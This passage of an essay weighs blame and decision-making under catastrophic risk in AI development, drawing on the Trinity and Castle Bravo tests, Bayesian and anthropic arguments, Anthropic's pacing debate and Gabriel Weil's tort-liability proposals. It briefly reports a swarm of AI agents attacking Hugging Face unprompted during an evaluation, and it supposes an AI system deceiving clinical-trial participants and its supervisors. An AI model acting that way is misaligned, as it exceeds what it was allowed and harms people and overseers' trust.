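The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less". When Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations.

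Horgan's note on the interview gives the figure as one in *three million*, which is nine times smaller. LA-602 doesn't help decide between the two figures, because the safety factor it reports is a ratio of energies and can't simply be converted into odds.

If Compton did set such a limit, he was far stricter than some AI builders seem to be. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all meant about 6,900 expected deaths. Evan Hubinger's figure for AI, more than 10%, is over 33,000 times the three-in-a-million limit. Buck also quotes Compton as saying that Nazi slavery would be better than running "the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that rules out even the small chance the limit allows.

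### The lithium mistake

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, or five or six million tons of TNT, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the bombs dropped on Japan.

The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers knew would help produce the explosion. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 and produced tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium.

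Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. In the official history *Castle Bravo* (2013), Kunkle and Ristvet say that about 665 islanders received too much radiation, and that no other American nuclear test caused prompt harm to civilians. The authorities evacuated more than 230 people from three atolls, one of which, Rongelap, became uninhabitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. Fallout also exposed all 23 crewmen of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 80 miles east of the test site, and one of them died several months later, the Nuclear Museum reports. The National Security Archive cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout from American tests could account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

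Both calculations relied on assumptions about poorly understood nuclear reactions. LA-602 assumed that nitrogen would react as easily as it could, so if that was wrong, the air was probably safer than calculated. Bravo's designers assumed that lithium-7 would hardly react, so an error would make the explosion bigger than they predicted. Someone could have noticed this difference before either bomb went off.

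### Careful or lucky

The atmosphere could not have caught fire during the Trinity test, so the physicists didn't narrowly escape disaster. Two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed this in 1979. They calculated that igniting even the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium as ours. But the Trinity physicists could still have been lucky to be right, like a student who guesses the correct answer in an exam. To find out, we have to look at their reasoning as it stood the night before the test.

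The physicists were careful in many ways. They raised the danger themselves, took it to a senior colleague and gave the calculation to more than one person. They could also draw on a comparison with stars, since before the war Bethe had studied how stars produce energy. But they had no measurements of the reaction, and if Bethe was right, Compton, one of the leaders responsible for the decision, hadn't read the best analysis. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who raised the same worry about an underwater test in 1946, thought any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

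They also needed to allow for mistakes in the calculation. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is really one in a hundred. The possible mistake alone then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, over three times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. A more precise calculation wouldn't remove this risk, but independent checks would reduce it, as would a second argument based on different assumptions.

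On this evidence, the Trinity physicists seem to have been careful about the physics but less careful about making sure the people in charge understood it. Bravo's designers may have been careful in other ways, but they relied on the weaker kind of assumption. These judgments don't depend on how either test turned out, although we know where to look for the Bravo designers' mistake because of the disaster.

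The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a comparable calculation. He calls the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system the "Compton constant" and puts it at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Companies would have to publish a number instead of just saying they feel good about their systems. But the Trinity physicists could use a well-tested theory of how nuclei behave. AI researchers have nothing as reliable for predicting what a new system will do, so a company's figure would probably be much easier to dispute than a safety factor for nitrogen.

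### What one success proves

According to the Mint columnist, opponents of AI regulation point out that scientists worried the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere and it didn't, and conclude that today's fears about AI will probably come to nothing too. At most, Trinity shows that one frightening prediction about one technology was wrong. Even an AI company's own successes are weaker evidence of its safety than we might expect.

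Suppose the true risk of catastrophe at a company's launch is either 1% or 30%, and we begin by thinking these equally likely. The launch goes well. This had a 99% chance of happening if the risk was 1%, and a 70% chance if it was 30%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the company was the safe kind is now:

(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.59

So survival has raised it from 50% to about 59%. If the company launches another system with the same risk, we should put the chance of catastrophe at about 13%, down from 15.5% before the first launch. That is still higher than the 10% risk at laboratories A and B.

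Ten successes are much better evidence. If the launches are independent and the risk is the same each time, a company with a 1% risk has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, and a company with a 30% risk has less than a 3% chance. The probability that the risk is 1% rises to about 97%. A single disaster would instead leave us about 97% sure that the risk had been 30%.

But each system an AI company launches is supposed to be more capable than the last, and it may fail in ways that its predecessors couldn't. The United States had already exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, so Bravo's designers learned almost nothing from it about lithium-7. Bethe wrote in 1946 that a detailed new check would be "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb, even though he expected future bombs to be safe as well.

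### Evidence that only survivors can have

The calculation assumes that survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way. Some philosophers and scientists doubt this when the alternative to survival is extinction. If an asteroid had killed all our ancestors, we would not exist to find its crater, so our history contains no such impacts, however common they are. This gap in the evidence is called the "anthropic shadow".

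*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model. In a simple version, 500 of 1,000 planets like ours suffer a great catastrophe, and observers survive or evolve on only 50 of those 500. The other 500 planets all have observers. If the inhabitants of all 550 planets pooled their histories, they would find a catastrophe in 9% of them, although the true rate was 50%. If no observers could exist after a catastrophe, they would find none. The paper defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure this kind of error.

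Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discuss a modern example in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* Some people had feared that an American particle collider might destroy the earth, perhaps by creating a black hole. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that even if similar natural events have been happening for billions of years, our survival doesn't by itself show that they are safe, because observers will always find that their own species has survived so far. They therefore used the time at which the earth formed to set a limit on the danger that this effect wouldn't distort. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the earth formed fairly late.

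Applied to an AI launch that could kill everyone, the sceptical argument goes like this:

1. If anyone is alive to look at the evidence after the launch, they will find that humanity survived.
2. This is true whether the risk was 1% or 30%.
3. So finding that humanity survived tells us nothing about which it was.

Critics reject the last step. In a standard example, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner from close range and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being killed, but his survival is still evidence that they meant to miss, because he was much more likely to survive if that was their intention. Similarly, a person is more likely to survive a launch with a 1% risk than one with a 30% risk, even though she couldn't have observed her own death.

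The disagreement is partly about what we should take as given. Suppose 1,000 planets each make the same launch. About 990 survive if the risk is 1%, and about 700 if it is 30%. Someone who reasons as if she were a random member of whatever population survives learns nothing from surviving, because every survivor sees the same thing under either hypothesis. Her probability that the risk is 1% stays at 50%. Someone who counts her own existence as evidence raises that probability, because more people like her survive if the risk is low. She puts it at 990 ÷ (990 + 700), which is again about 59%.

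For launches in our own lifetimes, the critics have the better argument, because we exist beforehand and can decide then how survival should change our estimate of the risk. Suppose that on the night before a launch, someone sells tickets that pay $1 if the risk was 1%, with a refund for everyone if nobody survives. A fair price is about 59 cents, since the ticket matters only if people survive. A buyer who still insisted the next morning that there was a 50% chance the risk had been 1% would have to value her ticket at 50 cents, 9 cents less than she paid, even though she had already taken survival into account when she bought it.

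This reply doesn't work as well for asteroids and other ancient dangers, because nobody was there beforehand to form an expectation. But the dispute makes little difference to a builder who wants a successful launch to prove she was careful. If the sceptics are right, one success leaves the probability at 50%, and if the critics are right, it rises to only 59%.

### Blame with nobody left to give it

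Suppose the flaw in B's system kills everyone instead of a million people. A's leaders die too, although their own system works perfectly. Nobody is left to blame B's leaders, who are also dead.

B's leaders can still be blameworthy if no one survives to judge them, because what a person deserves doesn't depend on what anyone does about it. A murderer who kills the only witness is no less guilty for getting away with it. The leaders' own deaths don't excuse them either, since we blame dead tyrants.

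This is easiest to accept if results don't affect blameworthiness, because then B's leaders were fully blameworthy before anyone died. On Talbert's account of resentment, eight billion people could properly have resented them the night before the launch. Everyone's death ended any such resentment, but it was no less appropriate while people were alive to feel it.

Believers in resultant luck have a harder case to explain. Extinction is about as bad as a result can be, so on their view B's leaders would come to deserve far more blame just when no one was left to blame them. This isn't a contradiction, because the leaders could deserve more blame even if nobody ever knew it, just as a tree can fall in a forest without anyone finding out. But someone who thinks the point of blame is to demand an answer or an apology may find it empty to talk about blame that nobody could ever express.

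Someone who believes in resultant luck can use Nagel's conditional judgments to say, before the launch, that the builders will be more to blame if it kills everyone than if it doesn't. That judgment can be right even if no one survives.

The *practice* of judging by results has a worse problem. Suppose 1,000 separate worlds each take a 10% risk of extinction. In about 900 of them, people survive, and many praise the builders for their courage. In the other 100 or so, no one is left to judge the builders. Anyone who judges such a gamble afterwards has survived it, so outcome bias can only make their judgment too lenient.

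### What the fear of blame can do

This also affects what builders have reason to do if they care about their reputations. Here is an illustrative formula:

expected reputation = (1 − *p*)*B* − *psD*

In this formula, *p* is the risk of disaster, *B* is the praise for a success, *D* is the blame for a disaster, and *s* is the chance that judges survive a disaster. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and, in arbitrary units, *B* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If judges are certain to survive (*s* = 1), the builder's expected reputation is 9 − 100 = −91, and she does better not to launch. If none can survive (*s* = 0), it is 9 − 0 = 9.

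She would therefore protect her reputation better by risking everyone's life than by taking the same risk with a million people's. Threatening her with more blame wouldn't deter her, because the size of *D* makes no difference when *s* is zero. Even at Tegmark's figure of 90%, she could expect to gain 1 unit of reputation. With these numbers, she could expect launching to improve her reputation whenever the chance that judges survive a disaster is below 9%.

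The formula also shows that she has less incentive to take precautions when judges are less likely to survive. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% would raise her expected reputation by 90.9 units if judges were certain to survive, but by only 0.9 if none would. An expensive year of safety testing might therefore be worth it to her only if judges would survive.

Survival isn't enough to make *s* equal to 1. The survivors also have to be able to hold someone to account, and people may blame those responsible for a disaster but have very little power over them. The Marshall Islanders survived Castle Bravo and knew what had happened to them. In May 1954 they petitioned for an end to nuclear tests in the area, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes the petition. In 2010, the US Supreme Court rejected another petition from the Marshallese, according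 to the Nuclear Museum.

The formula's most obvious omission is the builder's conscience. She may refuse to risk killing everyone because she thinks it would be wrong, and she can feel guilty about the risk before anything happens. If Buck reported him correctly, Compton was prepared to abandon the bomb for such reasons. If he had gone ahead and been wrong, nobody would have been left to criticise him, so he can't have set his limit to protect his reputation after a disaster.

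The builder would also die, along with everyone she loves. Sam Altman made a similar point in an interview the Mint columnist describes, often mentioning his children and saying, "Obviously we don't want to destroy the world". Suppose the builder counts her own death and her family's as a loss of 1,000 units. When no judges can survive, her total is 9 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, the same as if she had ignored her own death and everyone had survived to blame her.

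That deterrent works only on people who believe in the danger, though, so it doesn't stop a builder who mistakenly thinks the risk is one in a million. It also weakens if she expects her rivals to build the same thing. Suppose she thinks they would create a 9.5% risk of extinction without her, and that her own launch would raise it to 10%. Launching then adds only half a percentage point to her own chance of dying. That is an expected loss of 5 units, which still leaves her 4 units ahead.

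Even a builder who fully understands the danger may accept it for herself. People climb dangerous mountains, and a founder with an incurable illness might take a 10% risk of death for a good chance of a cure. But like Williams's trustee, she has the right to gamble only with what belongs to her.

The formula also leaves out blame that comes before the launch. If people criticise a builder for taking the risk, she loses reputation whether or not anyone survives. The same would be true of money if courts charged damages after near misses. Suppose a builder's customers, employees and neighbours learn that she accepts a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and their anger lowers her reputation by 20 units before she launches. Her expected reputation is then 9 − 20 = −11, even though nobody would be left to blame her if the launch killed everyone.

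## What a builder can go by before the outcome is known

A builder who ignores her reputation still has to decide whether to launch before she knows the result. In the two-laboratories example, things would have turned out best if A had launched its system and B had left its own off, but the leaders couldn't have acted on this because nobody could have known which system had the flaw. They have to decide on the evidence they have, and the sensible choice may be one they know won't turn out best.

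### The doctor and the three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson made this point with a medical case, which Mason (2013) quotes in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

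Jackson thinks Jill should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. That means she should not choose the drug most likely to be the best, since B and C each have an even chance of being the best and A has none. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, gives the values from Michael Zimmerman's version of the case: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure and −100 for death. B and C are therefore each worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 on average, while A is worth 40.

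Some philosophers, including Fred Feldman, still say that the right drug is the one that would cure the patient. Jackson replies that this can't guide Jill, because she doesn't know which drug that is. Mason points out that Feldman's sense of "right" is useful afterward. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug cures, she can say that B would have been the right choice, and choose better next time.

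An AI company may have an option like Jill's safe drug. Suppose its new system is worth +100 if it works and −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 10%. Abandoning the system is worth 0, and launching it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. The company could also spend a year on tests that would reveal any fatal flaw, and cancel the launch if it found one. Testing would subtract 10 from the value of any outcome, so this option is worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10 = 80. It is by far the best choice, even though the year will look like a mistake in hindsight whatever happens, because the company would have done better to launch a sound system or abandon a flawed one immediately. If the tests would catch only half of all fatal flaws, the year is worth 30 and is still the best choice, but if no test could find the flaw, as at B, the year is wasted.

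Zimmerman defends a theory of this kind in *Living with Uncertainty*. He adds that what people ought to do depends on their evidence, not their beliefs. If a leader's evidence supports a 30% risk but she has talked herself into believing it is 1%, she may act wrongly even if she acts exactly as a 1% risk would warrant. Zimmerman treats her responsibility as a separate issue, so we would still have to ask how she came to believe the lower figure.

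Zimmerman's main argument is that conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe is wrong, all things considered. A conscientious Jill would prescribe the safe drug while knowing that it isn't the best, so prescribing it can't be wrong. Smith objects that conscientious people do knowingly run a high risk of acting wrongly. If Jill were 99.998% sure that only the best drug was right, she should still prescribe the safe one, and it is hard to see why becoming certain should change that. This objection threatens Zimmerman's argument, but it doesn't challenge his conclusion that Jill should prescribe the safe drug.

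Mason prefers to ask what a *reasonable* person would believe in the circumstances. She admits this standard won't always guide someone who isn't reasonable. Overconfident founders will assume they meet it, so they need other people to check whether they do.

### Whether fear of blame is a reason for caution

A leader who believes in resultant luck may seem to have an extra reason to be careful. If she thinks a disaster would make her more blameworthy, she has her own moral record to protect as well as other people's lives.

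But that record is so bad because of the deaths, which she has already counted. Suppose she adds another loss of 50 for becoming more blameworthy. At a 10% risk, the value of launching falls from −10 to −15, but the danger to other people is unchanged. The extra 5 units represent only her own blameworthiness. A driver who slows down near a school to avoid becoming a killer is driving safely, but we would rather she did it to protect the children.

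Fear of blame can also lead a builder to choose the option with more expected deaths. Suppose a leader can launch a system with a 1% chance of killing a million people, or stand aside while a rival launches one with a 5% chance, and only her launch would prevent the rival's. The expected deaths are 10,000 if she launches and 50,000 if she doesn't. If she cares most about not being to blame for a disaster, she will stand aside. She might instead stand aside because she thinks it is wrong to endanger people herself, even to prevent something worse, but she could hold that view whether or not she believed in resultant luck.

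The fear still has some use as a test. If a leader imagines explaining the launch to bereaved parents and finds she has nothing decent to say, her reasons for launching are probably already poor. Someone who accepts the Control Principle can use the same test, so believing in resultant luck shouldn't change the leader's decision.

### When estimates fall on both sides of the line

Let *p* be the chance of disaster. With the same values as before, and 0 for refraining, building is worth:

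100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. At 5% building is worth 45, and at 25% it is worth −175. Informed estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. The forecasts that Tim Harford described are below it, while Evan Hubinger's and Dario Amodei's figures are above it. These estimates are for AI as a whole, so nobody can simply apply them to one company's launch, but people would disagree in the same ways about an estimate for a single launch. The threshold also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a disaster is worth −10,000, the risk has to be below about 1%.

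This is a problem for people who think results don't affect blameworthiness. They want to judge the leaders by the probabilities, but there is no single probability to use. On the same evidence, a judge who uses 5% will approve of the launch and one who uses 25% will condemn it. Believers in resultant luck have the same difficulty. They know from the result how many people died, but they also have to know how reckless the launch was, and one disaster or one success doesn't settle that.

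The philosopher James Lenman raised a more general doubt about judging actions by their consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost anything we do may have enormous effects that we can't foresee. Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, thinks this often needn't worry us. For all the bandit knew, killing the woman was just as likely to lead to a Hitler as sparing her, so the two possibilities cancel out. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are real arguments on each side that don't mirror each other, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

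A launch may change who is born in 2300, but this is simple cluelessness, because a builder has no evidence that the change would be for better or worse. Builders face complex cluelessness about whether a careful company makes its rivals more careful or just makes them hurry, because there is evidence for both.

One response is to use a range of probabilities. If a leader can say only that the risk is between 1% and 30%, building is worth between 89 and −230. She could take the midpoint, 15.5%, and get about −70, but she has no more evidence for that figure than for the others.

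A builder could also follow a more cautious rule. Smith imagines a doctor, Harry, who is treating a patient with a tremor and has no idea how likely each outcome is. Without treatment, the patient might lose the use of her right foot. One treatment might cost her the use of her left hand, and the other her right hand. Either loss would be much worse than losing the use of the foot. A senior colleague reliably tells Harry that doing nothing doesn't have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, following the minimax rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She doesn't think everyone must always follow minimax, but she thinks Zimmerman's argument would support it over his own theory.

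Mason suggests that this sort of caution may be right when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. That partly fits AI, since most of the people at risk own no shares in the companies. But minimax forbids building even if the chance of disaster is one in a million, when building is worth almost the full 100. And if a rival might cause the same disaster anyway, the worst outcome is the same whether the leader builds or not, so she can't use minimax to decide.

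A milder rule is to compare each option's worst *expected* value across the range of estimates. If the range is 1% to 30%, the worst value of building is −230, so the leader should refrain. If the range is 1% to 5%, the worst is 45, and she may go ahead. This rule allows small risks that experts broadly agree about, so it is more sensible than minimax. But one expert who says 30% can stop the launch, even if a hundred others say 1%, and a leader who chose the experts herself could leave that one out. For a launch that could kill everyone, the rule therefore seems reasonable only if somebody other than the builder decides whose estimates count.

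### Refraining as a gamble

All these calculations treat not building AI as safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. But Amodei also thought it reckless to build AI too fast.

People who die while waiting for a cure matter as much as people whom AI kills. Suppose a new system would save a million lives a year. A six-week delay would then lead to about 115,000 more deaths. But extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one in 70,000. The deaths of patients are a strong argument against giving up AI forever, but a weak one against a short delay that actually makes it safer.

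The argument about rivals is harder to answer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A company that stopped alone could reasonably have expected others to continue.

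Suppose the others would create a 15% risk without her company. With the same values, refraining is then worth −65 rather than 0. If her company's example makes everyone more careful and cuts the total risk to 12%, taking part is worth −32, which is still terrible but better than refraining. If her company makes the others hurry and raises the risk to 18%, taking part is worth −98.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives some evidence for the hopeful version, a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic gets others to race towards superintelligence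 as well as towards better safety, and that Anthropic's standard of safety is still far too low. Amodei's evidence shows that safety practices can spread, but not that they reduce the risk by more than the faster race increases it.

So refraining is also a gamble and needs a justification. But a company that waits can usually launch later, perhaps from a weaker position, while nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone.

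### The appeal to history

A leader who can't settle these questions may say that history will judge her. Historians do have advantages, since they often read documents the public never saw at the time, such as Truman's diary, and have less to gain from a flattering verdict.

But if she means that success will vindicate her, then like Gauguin she has nothing to justify her decision when she makes it. If she means that she doesn't have to explain herself yet, she is making the people who might die wait for an explanation. Historians may also disagree, as they still do about Heisenberg.

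If she means it, she can help the historians by writing down her estimate, her reasons and the objections she has heard. She should do this before she launches, because her memory of them will be unreliable afterwards. There is little reason to then withhold the record for fifty years.

### Judging the decision without the result

Good intentions aren't enough to justify a builder. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kant writes that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing, but he means a will that uses every means in its control, not a mere wish. We can ask what a builder did with those means without waiting for the result.

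A leader can examine how she formed her estimate. Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that developers are responsible for uses of their systems that they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. Someone who throws a rock at your head can't excuse himself by refusing to think about where it will land. Similarly, a leader can't excuse a low estimate that she reached by avoiding bad news.

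In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says the risk depends on what builders do, and that the right choices can make it very small. This matters because cutting the risk from 15% to 5% would raise the value of building from −65 to 45. But showing that care reduces the risk doesn't show that it reduces it enough. thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely.

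Amodei also has a great deal of money at stake. Quartz reported that he had called the trillions of dollars to be made from AI a "trap". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. His financial stake is a reason to want an estimate from people who don't own shares, though it doesn't show that his own estimate is wrong.

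Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", and he points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those occasions are some evidence of how its leaders choose. The lack of a catastrophe so far would be weak evidence about more capable systems. Looking at the same record, thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

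We can also ask whether a builder looked for warnings. In an essay from January 2026, Amodei criticised people who discussed the dangers in a "quasi-religious" way and called for extreme actions without enough evidence. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that this was a way of dismissing anyone much more worried than Amodei. By September Amodei himself wanted to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He deserves credit for changing his mind in response to evidence. But a builder who waits for an incident before she heeds warnings will be too late if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

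His plan for getting warnings earlier is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026). Karpf doubts that it will work. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours do to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. By December, thezvi thought that the access had fallen short of the promise, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Even limited access may turn up problems that a company would have missed, but the critics doubt that an evaluator who found one could make the company act on it.

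Whether a step can be undone matters most when the odds are unclear. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January 2027 to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, during which nobody may use that model for research on making the next one more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he said that no security incident had prompted the postponement, which, if true, means it was a precaution.

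Delays like these have drawbacks but leave the company free to go ahead later, while a release is harder to undo. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June proposal that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models. An agency could order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it couldn't recall a stolen copy. The danger can also begin before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Amodei's November proposals account for this by requiring risk assessments when a company starts training a model or using it internally.

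It is harder to say whether the people at risk have been consulted. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which is narrower than a say in whether companies should build it. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that midterm voters showed they were "unhappy about AI", but that legislation had largely stalled.

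No company could ask eight billion people for permission, but its leaders can support laws that would let elected governments stop them. Amodei supports such laws and wants officials to be able to block a model's training as well as its release. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that he also argued that companies should agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own rules. Until a law passes, the companies, rather than the public, decide whether to take the risk.

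Finally, a builder can say in advance what would make her stop. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that AI companies' "if-then commitments", promises to take certain precautions if their systems become dangerous in certain ways, were often fairly vague and not well justified. He defended them as early versions that companies could improve, and suggested that critics look at how often companies revise them. Critics should also look at when companies revise them, because a company that loosens a condition just as it is about to apply has not kept its commitment.

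Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi doubts that the company would notice if this were true, or stop if it did. The promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons to keep believing that they can build AI safely. The postponed pretraining has a more definite condition, because Anthropic says it will wait beyond January if its safety work isn't good enough by then. But Anthropic will also decide what is good enough. The condition would be much easier to check if the company published the test results it needed to see before January, and let an outsider decide whether it had seen them.

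## Holding builders to account before the outcome

Courts usually act only after harm has occurred. Tort law, under which people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts, makes whoever caused an injury pay for it, and the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful. This works well enough for car crashes but badly for the largest risks that AI builders take, because the worst outcomes would do more damage than anyone could pay for, or leave nobody alive to sue.

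### Harm too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains why suing an AI company after a disaster may not work in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast. After extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. A lesser disaster might stop the courts from working, and even if they still worked, the damages might be more than the company could pay. As Weil understands it, insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion. His interviewer adds that American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

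At that value, the million deaths at laboratory B would come to $10 trillion. If B's company were worth $100 billion and had a $10 billion insurance policy, paying for 11,000 deaths would use up both, so it would have no financial reason to prevent the other 989,000.

Weil also imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion. So the gamble is good for the company and bad for everyone else, even though the risk of catastrophe is far lower than most estimates builders have given.

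B's victims might recover nothing at all under current American law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that they would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and that simply not building the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. No available test could have found B's flaw, so its lawyers would have a strong defence. Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability instead, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. The law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers this way, as Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*

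### Charging for the near miss

Even under strict liability, courts can't make a company pay after a disaster that ruins it or kills everyone. Weil proposes making it pay earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for the larger risk.

Suppose an activity has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident the company can pay for, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million. The company will pay only if it has the smaller accident. For the company to expect to pay that $10 million, the court must add $1 billion to the damages for each smaller accident.

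Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the addition that each victim receives:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, here $10 million. *CP* is this victim's own loss, and *CT* is the total payable harm expected from the company's conduct. The last fraction compares this kind of accident with others, and we can set it to 1 for now. If the accident has one victim, who loses $10 million, then *CT* is a hundredth of that, or $100,000. *CP* ÷ *CT* is therefore 100, and *S* is $1 billion, as it should be.

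But Weil also writes that finding *CT* only requires estimating how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, *CT* is $10 million and *S* is only $10 million. The company would then expect to pay $100,000, a hundredth of the risk it created.

Weil's best-known example, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), has the same gap. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The court finds that the system also had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, and awards each participant an extra $20 million. These extra awards make the company bear the whole risk only if the harm to participants was certain to happen. If that harm had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the company could expect to pay only $200 million in extra awards,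 so they should have totaled $20 billion.

The fraction *EP* ÷ *EA* makes the addition larger for accidents more closely tied to the larger risk. *EP* measures how far precautions against this accident would also have reduced that risk. If halving the risk of the accident also halves the larger risk, *EP* is 1, and if it cuts the larger risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average *EP* across all harms for which damages can be paid. An accident in which a system deceives its supervisors might have twice the average *EP* and so attract twice the addition, while one in which a system misprints a label might attract none.

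### Estimating a risk that never materialised

Weil expects each side to call its own experts to estimate figures like the 0.2%, and a jury to choose between them. He thinks juries don't need to be accurate, because a company deciding whether to launch will respond to the average award, and errors in both directions cancel out.

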